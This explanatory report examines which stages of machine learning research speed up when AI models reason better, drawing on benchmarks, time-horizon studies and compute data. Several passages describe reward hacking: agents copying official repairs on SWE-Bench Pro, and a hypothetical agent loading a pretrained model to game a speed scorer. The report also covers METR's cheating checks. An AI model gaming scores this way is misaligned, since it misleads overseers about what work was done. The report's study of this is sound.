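# Which stages of machine learning research speed up when AI models reason better

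## The stages of machine learning research and what limits each

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build, train and test programs that learn from data. Much of their work now concerns large language models, which learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and program. AI companies use these models to help develop their successors, and newer models reason much better than older ones. Better reasoning speeds up some parts of this work more than others, because a project takes programming, machine time and a lot of waiting as well as thinking.

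Work on any one idea has four stages. Ideation is choosing questions and experiments. Coding is writing and debugging the programs an experiment needs. Experiment execution is running those programs, watching them and repairing them when they fail. Analysis is deciding what the results mean. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work in nearly the same way but include coding in the design of experiments. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a coarser split in *When AI builds itself*, its account of how AI has changed the company's work. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training, while research covers the choice of experiments and the reading of results.

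### One idea from start to finish

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over hundreds of thousands of small steps. A rule called the optimiser computes each step. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps and usually rises to a peak early in training, then falls. Most recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and keeps training stable. In its standard form, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is a constant.

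*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposes a small change to weight decay in Muon, an optimiser that has spread quickly since 2025. It multiplies the decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so each step scales the weights by 1 − η²λ/η_max. Decay then acts at full strength when the learning rate is at its peak and weakens as the rate falls.

Ideation here required thinking and reading, but no computer. Apte's argument starts from two classic conditions on learning rates over endless training, which are that the rates sum to infinity and their squares sum to a finite number. Standard weight decay pulls the weights towards zero in proportion to the learning rate η, so the total pull grows without limit, and training can settle at a point that does not minimise the model's error. A pull proportional to η² has a finite total and does not change where training settles.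 Ideation also required knowledge of the literature, since another researcher, Defazio, had already introduced the same rule for a different reason.

The idea takes only a few lines of code, but testing it takes much more. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, retested it on a single GPU (the kind of chip that trains most models) in a cluster that could evict a job at any time. Xin therefore built a chain of jobs that saved its state every 15 minutes and resumed from the last save, and the largest runs continued through 19 evictions. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers, whose accounts suggest that hypotheses come quickly and that coding and debugging take most of the time. One had spent at least a month on variants of a single model component. Those interviews predate today's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code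 on their own, so they are a baseline rather than a description of current practice.

The next stage is the training run, which is limited by machine time. At Apte's largest model size, about 930 million weights, the standard method needed 374,000 steps to reach its best result. Each step used about half a million tokens (word fragments), for a total of nearly 200 billion. Scaled decay reached the same result in 264,000 steps, about 30% fewer. During a run like this, people watch for failures and otherwise wait or do something else. A good engineer can make the training code faster beforehand, but each step builds on the one before it, and thinking harder will not speed up the run once it has started.

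Determining whether the 30% is real is a task for analysis, and in this case a hard one. Apte gave both methods the same learning rate and the same λ, and a setting that suits one method may not suit the other. Xin tuned each method separately, in 81 runs on models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters (the weights used to process any one token). At the smallest size, scaled decay cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.52 with shared settings but only 1.03 with both methods tuned, so about 90% of the gain had come from a poorly tuned baseline.

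It is too early to reject the idea, because the share of the gain that remained after tuning rose with model size, from about 10% to 21%, and Apte's models were far larger than Xin's. But the rise was measured at only three sizes, and at two of them Xin had only one run per setting. The obvious next experiment was a model with 51 million active parameters, but Xin lacked the compute to run it. By Xin's measurements of the chip's speed, one training run took about half an hour at the smallest size and 23 hours at the largest. At the next size up it would have taken about 16 days, and tuning takes many runs.

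A researcher also can't safely guess the answer from small models, because some optimisers' advantage shrinks as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that speedups of 1.3 to 1.4 times on models below a billion parameters fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. It also found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely used recipe could double training speed, which matches the largest speedups claimed for new optimisers.

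### Loops and infrastructure

Researchers rarely go through these stages just once and in order. Xin began with six runs to see whether there was any effect, then tried a grid of settings, and extended the grid wherever the best setting fell at its edge. Muon also went through the stages more than once. Its inventors published it in 2024, and other researchers then added weight decay and rescaled its updates to make it work in large-scale training, as *MeqMuon* (2026) recounts. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with versions that include those changes.

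Labs also do a lot of work that isn't tied to any single idea. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks done at a frontier lab, including keeping large clusters of chips working and recovering training runs that go wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the list's six phases to sort the work of the company's own agents: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The first two phases roughly make up ideation, and the next three match the other stages. The four-stage scheme doesn't include communication.

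OpenAI also says that before an improvement reaches a main model, researchers must design it, write tests of model performance, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs during training, and merge it into the core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up everything else, so an idea that took an afternoon to think of may spend most of its development time waiting on other people.

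### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train one largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, writing out intermediate steps. A scoring program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. In use, the model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again before answering.

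Research judgements are hard to mark. Marking is easiest when a program can check the result quickly and with little compute, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass its tests. But the only sure way to check whether Apte's idea deserves a 16-day run is to do the run. A model could in principle learn that kind of judgement from records of past experiments, or by carrying over habits from mathematics and code. How well those habits carry over has to be measured.

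### Three uses of compute

AI companies use computing power, or compute, for three things: experiments that test ideas, final training that produces the models they release, and inference, which means running finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the companies' own research agents.

Final training accounts for a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending covers experiments, models that the companies never released, and the generation of training data. These shares of spending can differ from shares of calculations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final training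 does, between runs, after failures and during debugging.

Inference spending is also large. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on research and development compute. Such splits go out of date quickly. OpenAI's 2024 proportions may no longer hold, since according to Epoch AI it committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

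The three uses compete for the same chips. A chip running a research agent cannot also run the experiment that the agent has designed, so AI labour takes computing power away from the experiments it depends on.

### Two senses of "sensitive to reasoning gains"

Better reasoning can speed up a stage of research directly or indirectly. The direct effect is that the model finishes the stage's own work sooner, such as finding a bug in ten minutes instead of a day. The indirect effect is that better reasoning in one stage reduces what another stage needs. For example, choosing an experiment well saves machine time, even though the machines run no faster.

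Xin's tuning is an example of the indirect sense. The learning rate and the strength of decay interact, and good pairs of values lie along a narrow diagonal. Xin followed a Microsoft procedure that searches over the learning rate and the product of the learning rate and decay strength, then fits a smooth curve to the results to locate the best setting. Someone had to understand the problem to set up the search this way, and as a result the best setting can be found in a modest number of runs.

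Researchers disagree about how much of this gain remains. Some whom the institute Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* saw possible savings in better experiment design, fewer subtle bugs and better allocation of resources. They weighed these savings against the compute that large experiments need, the collection of real-world data and the time that runs take. They were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, because some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale.

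The indirect effect can also be harmful, because people want to run more code when it takes less work to write. Anthropic says that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and that its staff have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In that situation, faster coding lengthens the queue for chips unless the choice of experiments also improves.

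### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If a part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p).

In an invented example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, one research cycle takes 100 hours: 15 of ideation, 35 of coding, 40 of waiting for runs and 10 of analysis.

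| Case | Ideation | Coding | Runs | Analysis | Total hours | Times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 15 | 35 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 15 | 3.5 | 40 | 10 | 68.5 | 1.46 |
| The same, with half the runs | 15 | 3.5 | 20 | 10 | 48.5 | 2.06 |
| All thinking and coding instant, runs unchanged | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 |

Making coding ten times faster makes the whole cycle less than one and a half times faster, and raises the share of time spent waiting for runs from 40% to 58%. Halving the number of runs then saves another 20 hours, more than making ideation instant would. Better reasoning can produce this saving indirectly, by reducing the number of runs needed. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the cycle could be at most 2.5 times faster with the same number of runs, or 5 times faster with half as many.

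Human work can also be the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that as it produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. OpenAI expects the same pattern in general, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

Unlike the person in the example, who works on one idea and sits idle during the runs, researchers work on several projects at once. An hour of waiting on any one project therefore matters less, and the lab's total stock of chips matters more. If the chips are already busy, finishing ten times as many programs does not produce ten times as many results. The central question is then how far extra thought can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another.

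### What each kind of evidence could show

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers compare a model that reasons at length with a version that doesn't, keeping as much else as possible the same. They can attribute a gain to reasoning, rather than to newer training data or better tools, only with this design. The evidence is limited to the tasks on which they have run such comparisons.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, can show whether a model can do a given task, but they are weaker evidence of whether research goes faster as a result. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, while real research has vague goals, long horizons and messy feedback. Tests of how well a model chooses ideas or interprets results can fill part of that gap if they compare the model's judgement with known experimental results.

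Having AI agents carry out a complete project can show whether the stages fit together and where the process fails, which testing each stage separately would not. How much the result proves depends on who chose the problem and who wrote the scoring rule.

Staff surveys can cover every stage, including those that nobody knows how to score, but they record only impressions. A timed trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI and measures how long they take, so it can show whether AI caused any difference. But skilled participants are expensive, and the tools have often changed by the time the results come out.

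Company records show how much code staff merge in practice, how many experiments they run, and where the compute goes. But much else changes at the same time, so a shift of compute towards internal agents might mean that AI is doing more of the research, or only that the company has bought more chips. Chan and colleagues add that outsiders may struggle to check figures that companies collect about themselves.

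Of these methods, only economic models of labour and compute combine the stages into an overall pace of progress. They can show which assumptions must hold for faster thinking to produce much faster research, and how much the result changes with, for example, the elasticity of substitution, but their inputs must come from other sources.

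## Separating gains in reasoning from other progress

With each new model, developers change the pretraining (the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text), the reinforcement learning that follows, the tools the model can use, and how long it may work on a task. If a new model scores higher than an old one at writing research code, the score alone doesn't show that better reasoning was the cause. Forecasters need to know the cause, because a gain that came from better tools is little help in predicting what the next improvement in reasoning will do.

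Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on maths and science tests, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to total training compute. The estimate is rough and depends on guessing which older model each reasoning model was developed from.

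Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of better reasoning by comparing trends before and after reasoning models arrived, stopping models from reasoning in writing, and making the same model reason more.

### Trends before and after 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the pace of progress changed around that time on four measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. The second is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The other two are an index of maths benchmarks and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing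 code.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each measure's record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest (with METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale). Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, with no sign of a break.

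Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and the best earlier models by 6. But it counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the estimate for earlier models uses no data after that date. Any other improvements in 2025 and 2026, such as in training data or tools, therefore add to the rate for reasoning models. Even in 2024, several things changed within a few months, which Epoch AI lists as heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the written reasoning itself.

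The date of the break is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places it in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. Refitting the curve many times with some models left out gave a date before mid-May in 95% of cases. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in April 2024 for the ECI but in October for METR's horizons. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that labs were already using reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score quickly before their models wrote long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software for a model that didn't write such chains. If the reader is right, part of the acceleration came from the training method and not from longer thinking.

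Pairs of closely related models give a cleaner comparison, and Epoch AI's data include a few. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, which score 139.0 without extended reasoning and 144.8 with it. Each gap equals about a year of progress at the old rate. However, the "Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores only about one point higher than the standard version, and most of these scores are uncertain by a few points. Comparing such pairs can measure the initial jump, but it doesn't explain the faster growth afterwards.

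That growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that labs got a temporary boost by scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026, record scores on the ECI were still following the faster trend.

### Switching written reasoning off

A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured what models can do without one. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to make each model answer immediately.

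The team then needed to know how long each question takes a person. For some benchmarks it had recorded times, for others it ran small trials, and for the rest it used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. For each model it fitted a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a question that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and h is the horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time.

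The horizon without written reasoning has doubled every 373 days since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. In the 2025 study that Ward and colleagues use for comparison, METR's horizons for agents that reason in writing doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. METR's figure comes from long software tasks and the other mostly from questions with short answers, so the tasks differ as well as the reasoning. The 95% interval around 373 days runs from 167 to 691, which includes METR's 182. A second measure, the fewest tokens that the small reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve each question, gave a doubling time of 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. This supports the slow trend, but the questions are measured in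 different units. Requiring an instant answer may also lower the score of a model trained to reason first. A clean measurement would run every generation of models on the same tasks twice, with and without a chain of thought.

Still, three minutes is too short for almost any complete piece of research. Better instant judgement could improve single steps, such as recognising a familiar error message, but to find an unfamiliar bug or plan a set of experiments, a model will usually need to write out its reasoning.

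### More effort from the same model

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Raising it leaves the model's weights, knowledge and tools unchanged, so this is the most tightly controlled of the three designs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the effort. Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but not always. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks in a computer terminal at its "high" setting and 73 at "xhigh". It attempted each task only once per setting, so a difference of three could easily be luck.

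Some of the apparent gain from higher effort came from looking up answers rather than from reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks, asks agents to repair real software, and its files included a history where an agent could find the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

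Effort can also change how many actions an agent takes. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that with more effort, agents on τ²-bench thought longer between turns but took about the same number of turns, while agents on SWE-bench Verified also took more turns. An agent that takes more turns gets more feedback from its tools, so a higher score may come from the extra feedback as well as from the extra thought.

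An agent that reasons less can also need more steps to finish the same task. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the agent averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.6 times as much. In software, each extra step is quick to run, but if each one were a training run, a little reasoning would save a lot of machine time.

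Changing the limit on a model's thinking may also have no effect on how much it thinks. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 could use up to 32,000 tokens of thinking per request in one condition and 4,000 in another. It typically used about 400 in both, so the comparison can't show whether thinking helps.

Few tests of effort use research tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a lab's daily work. It gives an agent a small pretrained model, one GPU and ten hours to train the model to score as well as possible on a given benchmark. The agent has to find data, write the training code, run it and decide what to try next. Averaged over benchmarks, the pretrained models score 7.5 before further training, and their developers' own finished versions score 51.1.

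| Agent's model | Effort | Score | Tokens per run | Time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 15.5 | 1.05 million | 3 h 45 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 19.7 | 0.96 million | 4 h 3 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 17.2 | 1.89 million | 5 h 29 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 13.8 | 10.6 million | 53 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 17.8 | 29.1 million | 1 h 39 min |

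High effort helped the newer model and seems to have hurt the older one, but the differences between medium and high effort are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so neither result is firm. Rank and colleagues suspect that the older model filled its working memory with its own reasoning and had to keep compressing it. High effort took longer with both models, and nearly twice as long with GPT-5.3 Codex.

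The evidence so far shows almost no benefit from extra reasoning when choosing experiments. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) tested an agent that picks the next experiment with help from a statistical model of the results so far. Its three tasks were optimizing an artificial test function, a neural network's settings and a chemical reaction. Final results were almost the same with thinking set to "off" as with "high", and on the chemical reaction "off" did slightly better early on. However, the agent had to write a rationale before every choice, so it still reasoned with thinking off. The statistical model may also have left little room for extra reasoning to help. The result is a reason to doubt that more reasoning brings large gains on problems this narrow, but it is weak evidence about choosing which question to study.

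### Why checkable rewards favour some stages

Reinforcement learning suits some stages better than others because it depends on scoring results quickly and with few resources. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, and it can check fairly soon whether a repair to a crashed training job worked. In analysis, a program can check a calculation, but not whether an improvement on small models will hold on large ones. The choice of experiments is the hardest to score, as Apte's idea showed. Reasoning training should therefore help coding most, then the repair of runs, then the routine parts of analysis, and the choice of experiments least.

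That prediction assumes that training on one kind of task mainly improves performance on similar tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?*, using a small model with 4 billion weights. After they trained it on 5,000 maths problems with automatic checking, its score on a coding test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems contained almost no programming. Its win rate in open-ended conversation also rose, from 4.3% to 29.9%. When they instead trained the model on conversations, judged by a second model trained on human preferences, that win rate reached 61.2%, and its maths improved almost as much as it had with the maths training.

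So skills do carry over, but the gain outside checkable tasks was less than half of what direct training achieved. A learned judge can also replace an automatic checker, though a good judge is hard to find for research. People can say at once which of two chat replies they prefer, but they may have to run two experiments to know which was the better choice.

The trends mostly fit the prediction. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. In its earlier comparison of related models, Epoch AI found large gains on competition mathematics and almost none on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Exceptions included a test of open-ended answers, on which reasoning models did well, and only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no gain.

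Progress on WeirdML V2 didn't accelerate, although a program scores it and it is closer to machine learning research than the other three measures. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. An acceleration could also have gone unnoticed, because only about a year of data predates reasoning models. If the result holds, being easy to score is not enough for progress on a task to accelerate, and reasoning models may bring smaller gains where attempts are limited, as they are when each one is an expensive training run.

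The study without chain of thought can't test the prediction, because its figure for models with reasoning covers only software. The effort experiments roughly fit the prediction, with frequent gains on software tasks, mixed results on PostTrainBench and no gains on experiment choice. But this pattern comes from only a handful of models, and the experiment choice result comes from a single agent.

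### Better thinking or more of it

A reasoning model can improve by thinking better or by thinking for longer. Training it to think better uses compute once, while thinking for longer uses inference compute every time the model runs, on chips that could be running experiments.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users turn extended thinking off, and split the early gain about evenly between reasoning training and longer thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Ord therefore estimated what the newer model would score if it wrote only as much as the older one, and counted only its remaining lead as better thinking.

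| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has not confirmed. They also cover only one early reasoning model. In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which would make better thinking the route that needs more compute.

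Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to treating all growth in token use as inference scaling. A task that takes a person a week needs more tokens than one that takes an hour, however efficient the model is. The better measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, and Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from raising that fraction. Its graphs illustrate the argument with invented numbers, so they don't settle the question. The answer determines whether a research lab that gives AI larger tasks must divert chips from experiments in proportion to the work done or much faster.

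None of the three designs separates better thinking from longer thinking across successive generations of models. They also don't separate reasoning from the other habits that reinforcement learning teaches, such as using tools well, checking work and not giving up. A model that learned more in pretraining can make better use of the same reasoning, and there is no single correct way to divide the resulting gain between the two. An experiment could still measure how pretraining and reasoning interact by giving several pretrained models different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing each at several lengths of reasoning. The large AI companies have the models to do this at the frontier, but outsiders have to work with released models, in which all of these factors have changed together.

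## Benchmarks of coding and experiments with automatic scoring

Few studies vary only a model's reasoning, so most of the evidence on coding and running experiments comes from benchmarks that compare whole models. These benchmarks mostly use tasks that a program can score quickly, so they probably show reasoning models at their strongest.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method behind the most widely quoted of these measures. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, first do each task as fast as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. It estimates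 the time for tasks where it has no reliable measurements.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits the same kind of curve that Ward and colleagues used, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In an invented example, a model has a horizon of two hours and the steepness β is 1. The curve then predicts an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. A lab that needs work to succeed four times out of five could give this model tasks of only up to half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

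A model's odds of success on individual tasks near its horizon can also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a research project includes a step of the kind the model always fails, a person has to do that step, because retrying won't help.

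The horizon measures only how hard the tasks are, though people often mistake it for the time an agent spends working. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. This is fairly direct evidence that models speed up coding, but only on tasks where they succeed, and the advantage should shrink when a task includes long training runs.

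### The November 2026 update

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

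Results were weaker on tasks that required more compute. If this is because an agent can make fewer attempts at them, the weakness will matter more in a lab than on most benchmarks, since a single lab experiment can occupy many chips for days. METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on those than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

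METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. After a revision in January 2026, its collection had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the interval was so wide because models could do almost all of the benchmark. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

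Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and probably cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR treats the human time for each task as exact and leaves out failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time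 could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered one GPT-4 version's horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

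To fit its curve, METR also assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

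Some of the acceleration around 2024 may have come from the tasks rather than from reasoning. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour, so models crossed the easy stretch just when the trend seemed to steepen. The easy stretch can't explain why horizons have kept doubling so fast since then, at lengths of many hours.

### Clean tasks and gamed scores

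METR's tasks are self-contained, so that people and agents start on equal terms. A person who already knows a project would often finish the same work sooner, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Real work is also messier than these tasks, and in METR's earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly written or documented for a colleague to use.

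Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from METR's scale are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons instead of using direct measurements, and each company chose and scored its tasks in its own way. But METR's own results on messy work also suggest a large gap in this direction.

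Another weakness of automatic scoring is that an agent can earn a high score without doing the work. Suppose an agent has to make a training program faster, and the scorer checks only the time taken and the quality of the finished model. The agent could load an already trained model and finish almost at once. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can encourage it, since training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, whether or not the developers intended it.

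METR removed or rewrote some tasks in January because agents could game them too easily. It also searches each set of runs for signs of cheating, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores. Some benchmarks get less scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, agents could copy the official repairs until Sun and colleagues removed them. A more capable model may also find loopholes that earlier models missed, so the score on an unchanged benchmark can rise faster than the skill it is supposed to measure.

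Gaming makes the speed of research harder to measure. It also reduces the time an agent saves, because a researcher who can't trust the agent's reported speedup has to check its work.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic tests every new Claude model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

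Because the task stays the same, the test gives a clean comparison between generations of models, and the improvement within a year is very large. The 52-fold speedup is harder to interpret. Speedups multiply, so separate improvements that each double the speed would reach 4 after two of them and 52 after just under six. Counted this way, Mythos Preview found nearly three times as much improvement as a person does in a working day, even though 52 is thirteen times 4. The comparison also covers only one working day, and a person with a month might get far beyond 4.

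Anthropic warns that the result is not a speedup of real-world training. The test's starting code was evidently inefficient, since a person can make it four times as fast in a day. Engineers at a large lab have already spent years optimizing the code that trains their main models, and the chips can do only so many calculations a second. Models may still speed up that code, but a factor of 52 is unlikely.

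Even so, better coding does reduce machine time here, because faster training code shortens every run that uses it. Optimizing a piece of code gives a one-time gain, and further gains get harder as the code approaches the limits of the chip. The gain should be largest for new experimental code, which researchers usually write in a hurry and seldom tune.

### Rerunning published research

Repeating someone else's experiment takes less invention and more routine work, such as installing old software, finding the right settings and working out why a program crashes. CORE-Bench tests this by giving an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

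For a lab, this means that an agent can probably take over much of the setup when researchers want to try a published method. However, CORE-Bench is easier than most lab work because the code and the right answer already exist, so an agent can tell when it has gone wrong. The papers also come from fields such as medicine and social science as well as computer science, and few need nearly as much computing power as a large training run.

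METR's RE-Bench (2024), now mainly of historical interest, gave people and agents seven open-ended tasks in machine learning engineering. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents. At that time, agents found the first improvements quickly but gained much less than people from extra time. METR has since added RE-Bench tasks to the collection it uses to measure time horizons, and its November results on coding and optimisation show that the human lead has mostly gone.

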